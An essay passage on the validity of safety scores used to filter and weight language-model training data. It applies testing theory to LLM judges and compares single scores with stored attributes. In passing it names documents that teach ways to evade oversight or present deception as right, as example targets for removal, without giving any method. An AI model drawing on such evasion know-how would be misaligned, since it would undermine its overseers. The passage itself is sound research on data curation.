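Some of the prompt's rules do suit a filter. The judge gives the highest score that any part of the text deserves instead of adding up points, so one terrible paragraph is enough to give the whole document a high score. The small classifiers work similarly, splitting a long text into chunks and taking the highest score. Taking the highest score makes false alarms much more common in long documents. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its mistakes are independent, it flags 1% of harmless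 one-chunk documents and about 40% of harmless 50-chunk documents.

Maini and colleagues say they prioritized recall, and that other applications might need better accuracy across the levels. But even a perfectly accurate version of this score would measure suitability for a general audience. That suits one of their uses for it, choosing pages to rewrite, because several of their rewriting prompts ask for a version for middle-school students.

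### Validity belongs to a use of the score

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other professional bodies, rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" because each new use of a score has to be justified. For example, a school that uses one mathematics test to place pupils in classes and to decide who graduates needs evidence for both uses.

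Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, likewise treats validity as a property of a score's meaning and of the actions based on the score. Messick's definition of a score includes ratings of objects, such as the quality of artistic products, so it can cover ratings of documents. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) draws on the Standards to check AI systems that grade written answers.

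Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it should measure, as when a toxicity classifier misses politely worded contempt. It can also pick up something irrelevant, as when the classifier penalises a dialect. What counts as irrelevant depends on the use. A science test with difficult wording understates what poor readers know about science, but the wording is legitimate if the test only has to predict success in a job that requires both reading and science. Similarly, a document's subject is relevant to a filter for virology but not to a tag for cruelty.

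Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out every step from the score to its use and checking each one. For SafeLM's score as a filter, the steps might be:

1. Documents that score 1 or more contain something unsafe.
2. Training on them makes a model behave worse.
3. Leaving them out makes it behave better.

The first step may be mostly true, but the third failed for SafeLM, where keeping only documents that scored 0 made the model less safe. On Kane's account, this result counts against using the score as a filter but doesn't necessarily discredit its interpretation, so the score could still be a good measure of suitability for general audiences. Showing that a score means what it should does not validate any particular use of it.

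Kane adds that more ambitious claims need more support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the same point about broad conclusions from machine-learning benchmarks. An expert can check the modest claim that a text contains a working method for evading a monitor. Calling the text "aligned" is far more ambitious, because it implies something about how a model will behave after reading it.

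The comparison with testing has limits. A pupil knows a certain amount of algebra before anyone sets a test, but a document's effect on a model depends on the rest of the corpus, as it did with the 4chan text. Careful readers can therefore check a description of a document but can't establish what it does in training. Developers can train two small models, one with the documents and one without, whereas a school can't teach the same pupil twice, so developers have less excuse than schools for not testing the consequences of a score.

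In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) argues that what a score means and whether to act on it should be judged separately, with different evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a blood test for prostate cancer, whether a high reading indicates cancer is a separate question from what follows from treatment.

This objection supports having a general score. If a developer can establish once what the score means, they can decide on each use separately without redefining it. That works for the blood test, because cancer is the same thing whatever the doctor does next, but not for "aligned", because the order in which the story and the paper rank depends on what the developer wants to know. It should work much better for narrower properties, such as whether a text contains a working method or approves of deception.

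### One score or several

Developers can use a general score to compare corpora and can reuse it in later projects, and scoring a corpus once takes less work than scoring it three times. Maini and colleagues also propose publishing a safety report card with every dataset, which would show how its documents score. These report cards would only work if everyone used the same scale.

Asking one question instead of three should save little computing, though, if all three can be answered in one pass. Idahl and colleagues trained small models that give each document 18 labels, including educational value, commercial bias and safety. The largest takes about 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents, or 10,300 for a billion, and most of that time goes on reading the documents rather than writing the labels.

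People's time is harder to save. The rubric for those 18 labels took about two weeks to develop and is about 8,000 words long, and every extra label needs its own audit. Idahl and colleagues compared their labels only with the answers of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which may make some of the same mistakes.

They argue that a single score hides differences that matter. Among documents that another project had placed in its highest quality tier, they found some that were heavily biased marketing and others that contained little information. Conversely, a legal analysis may contain a lot of careful reasoning but get a low score for educational value.

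An appealing compromise is to store several narrow attributes, each with a probability, and work out the treatment from them. Three attributes are enough for the invented example:

| Document | Teaches a working way to evade oversight | Shows someone declining to deceive and saying why | Presents deception as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Research paper | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Transcript | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
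| Manual | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The removal rule drops any document above 0.02 in the first column, which is only the paper. For upweighting, the score is twice the second column minus twice the third, which gives −1 for the story, 1.9 for the transcript and 0 for the others. The tagging rule tags as bad any document above 0.10 in the third column, which is only the story. These rules reproduce the earlier treatments almost exactly. A developer can change a cut-off without running the judge again.

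There is good evidence that this approach works for choosing subjects. *Essential-Web v1.0* stored 12 labels for each document, which took about 90,000 GPU-hours, and then selected training text with simple filters. Models trained on these selections did 14.3% better on code, 24.5% better on science and engineering, and 8.6% better on medicine than models trained on the best web datasets other teams had built for each field, but 8% worse on maths. On a test of grade-school maths problems, the model trained on the *Essential-Web* selection scored 21.3%, against 26.4% for the model trained on the best purpose-built dataset, whose developers had also extracted the text from web pages with a tool designed for maths.

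The approach is promising for alignment, but no direct evidence supports it. None of those 12 labels concerns values, and Idahl and colleagues have not yet tested whether using them to select documents improves a model.

A developer can also learn the rule from experiments instead of writing it. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) selected training text using many random weightings of 25 quality scores. They trained a small model on each selection, measured how well it predicted a separate set of texts, and used the results to estimate the best weighting. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on text selected with that weighting scored 3.23 points higher on average than one trained on random text. Selecting with the best single score gave a gain of 2.38 points. To apply this method to values, the developer would replace the prediction test with a test of behaviour, and could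 learn a different weighting for each use.

Using a weighted sum to decide which documents to remove is risky, because a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. A guide to making a pathogen more contagious could pass the filter because it is clear and well organised. For dangerous knowledge, the rule should depend only on the dangerous attribute.

Combining probabilities can also go wrong. Suppose a document has a 50% chance of depicting fraud and a 50% chance of approving of what it depicts. The chance that it does both could be anything from 0 to 50%, and the stored numbers can't narrow that down. Even if the document certainly does both, it might be a news report that describes a fraud and praises the detective. If the developer needs to know whether a text approves of fraud, the judge has to answer that question directly.

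The stored attributes also can't capture a distinction that nobody asked the judge to make, because any rule based on them will treat two documents with identical attributes the same way. SafeLM scores both the transcript and the manual 0, so a developer who has only that score can't promote one without promoting the other. Adding probabilities doesn't help, because they only measure the judge's confidence in its answer to the original question. In MedSafetyWorld, even with a perfect harm label on every document, the model still combined harmless statements into a harmful answer.

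If an attribute is missing, a developer can run a new judge to add it, though not necessarily on every document. For one of its maths datasets, Essential-Web ran a specialised classifier on only the 116 million documents already labelled as mathematics, about 0.5% of the corpus. A developer looking for good examples to repeat could likewise use the stored attributes to find likely candidates and a new rubric to choose among them. This is much riskier when looking for dangerous knowledge, because the new judge is never run on documents that the old attributes missed.
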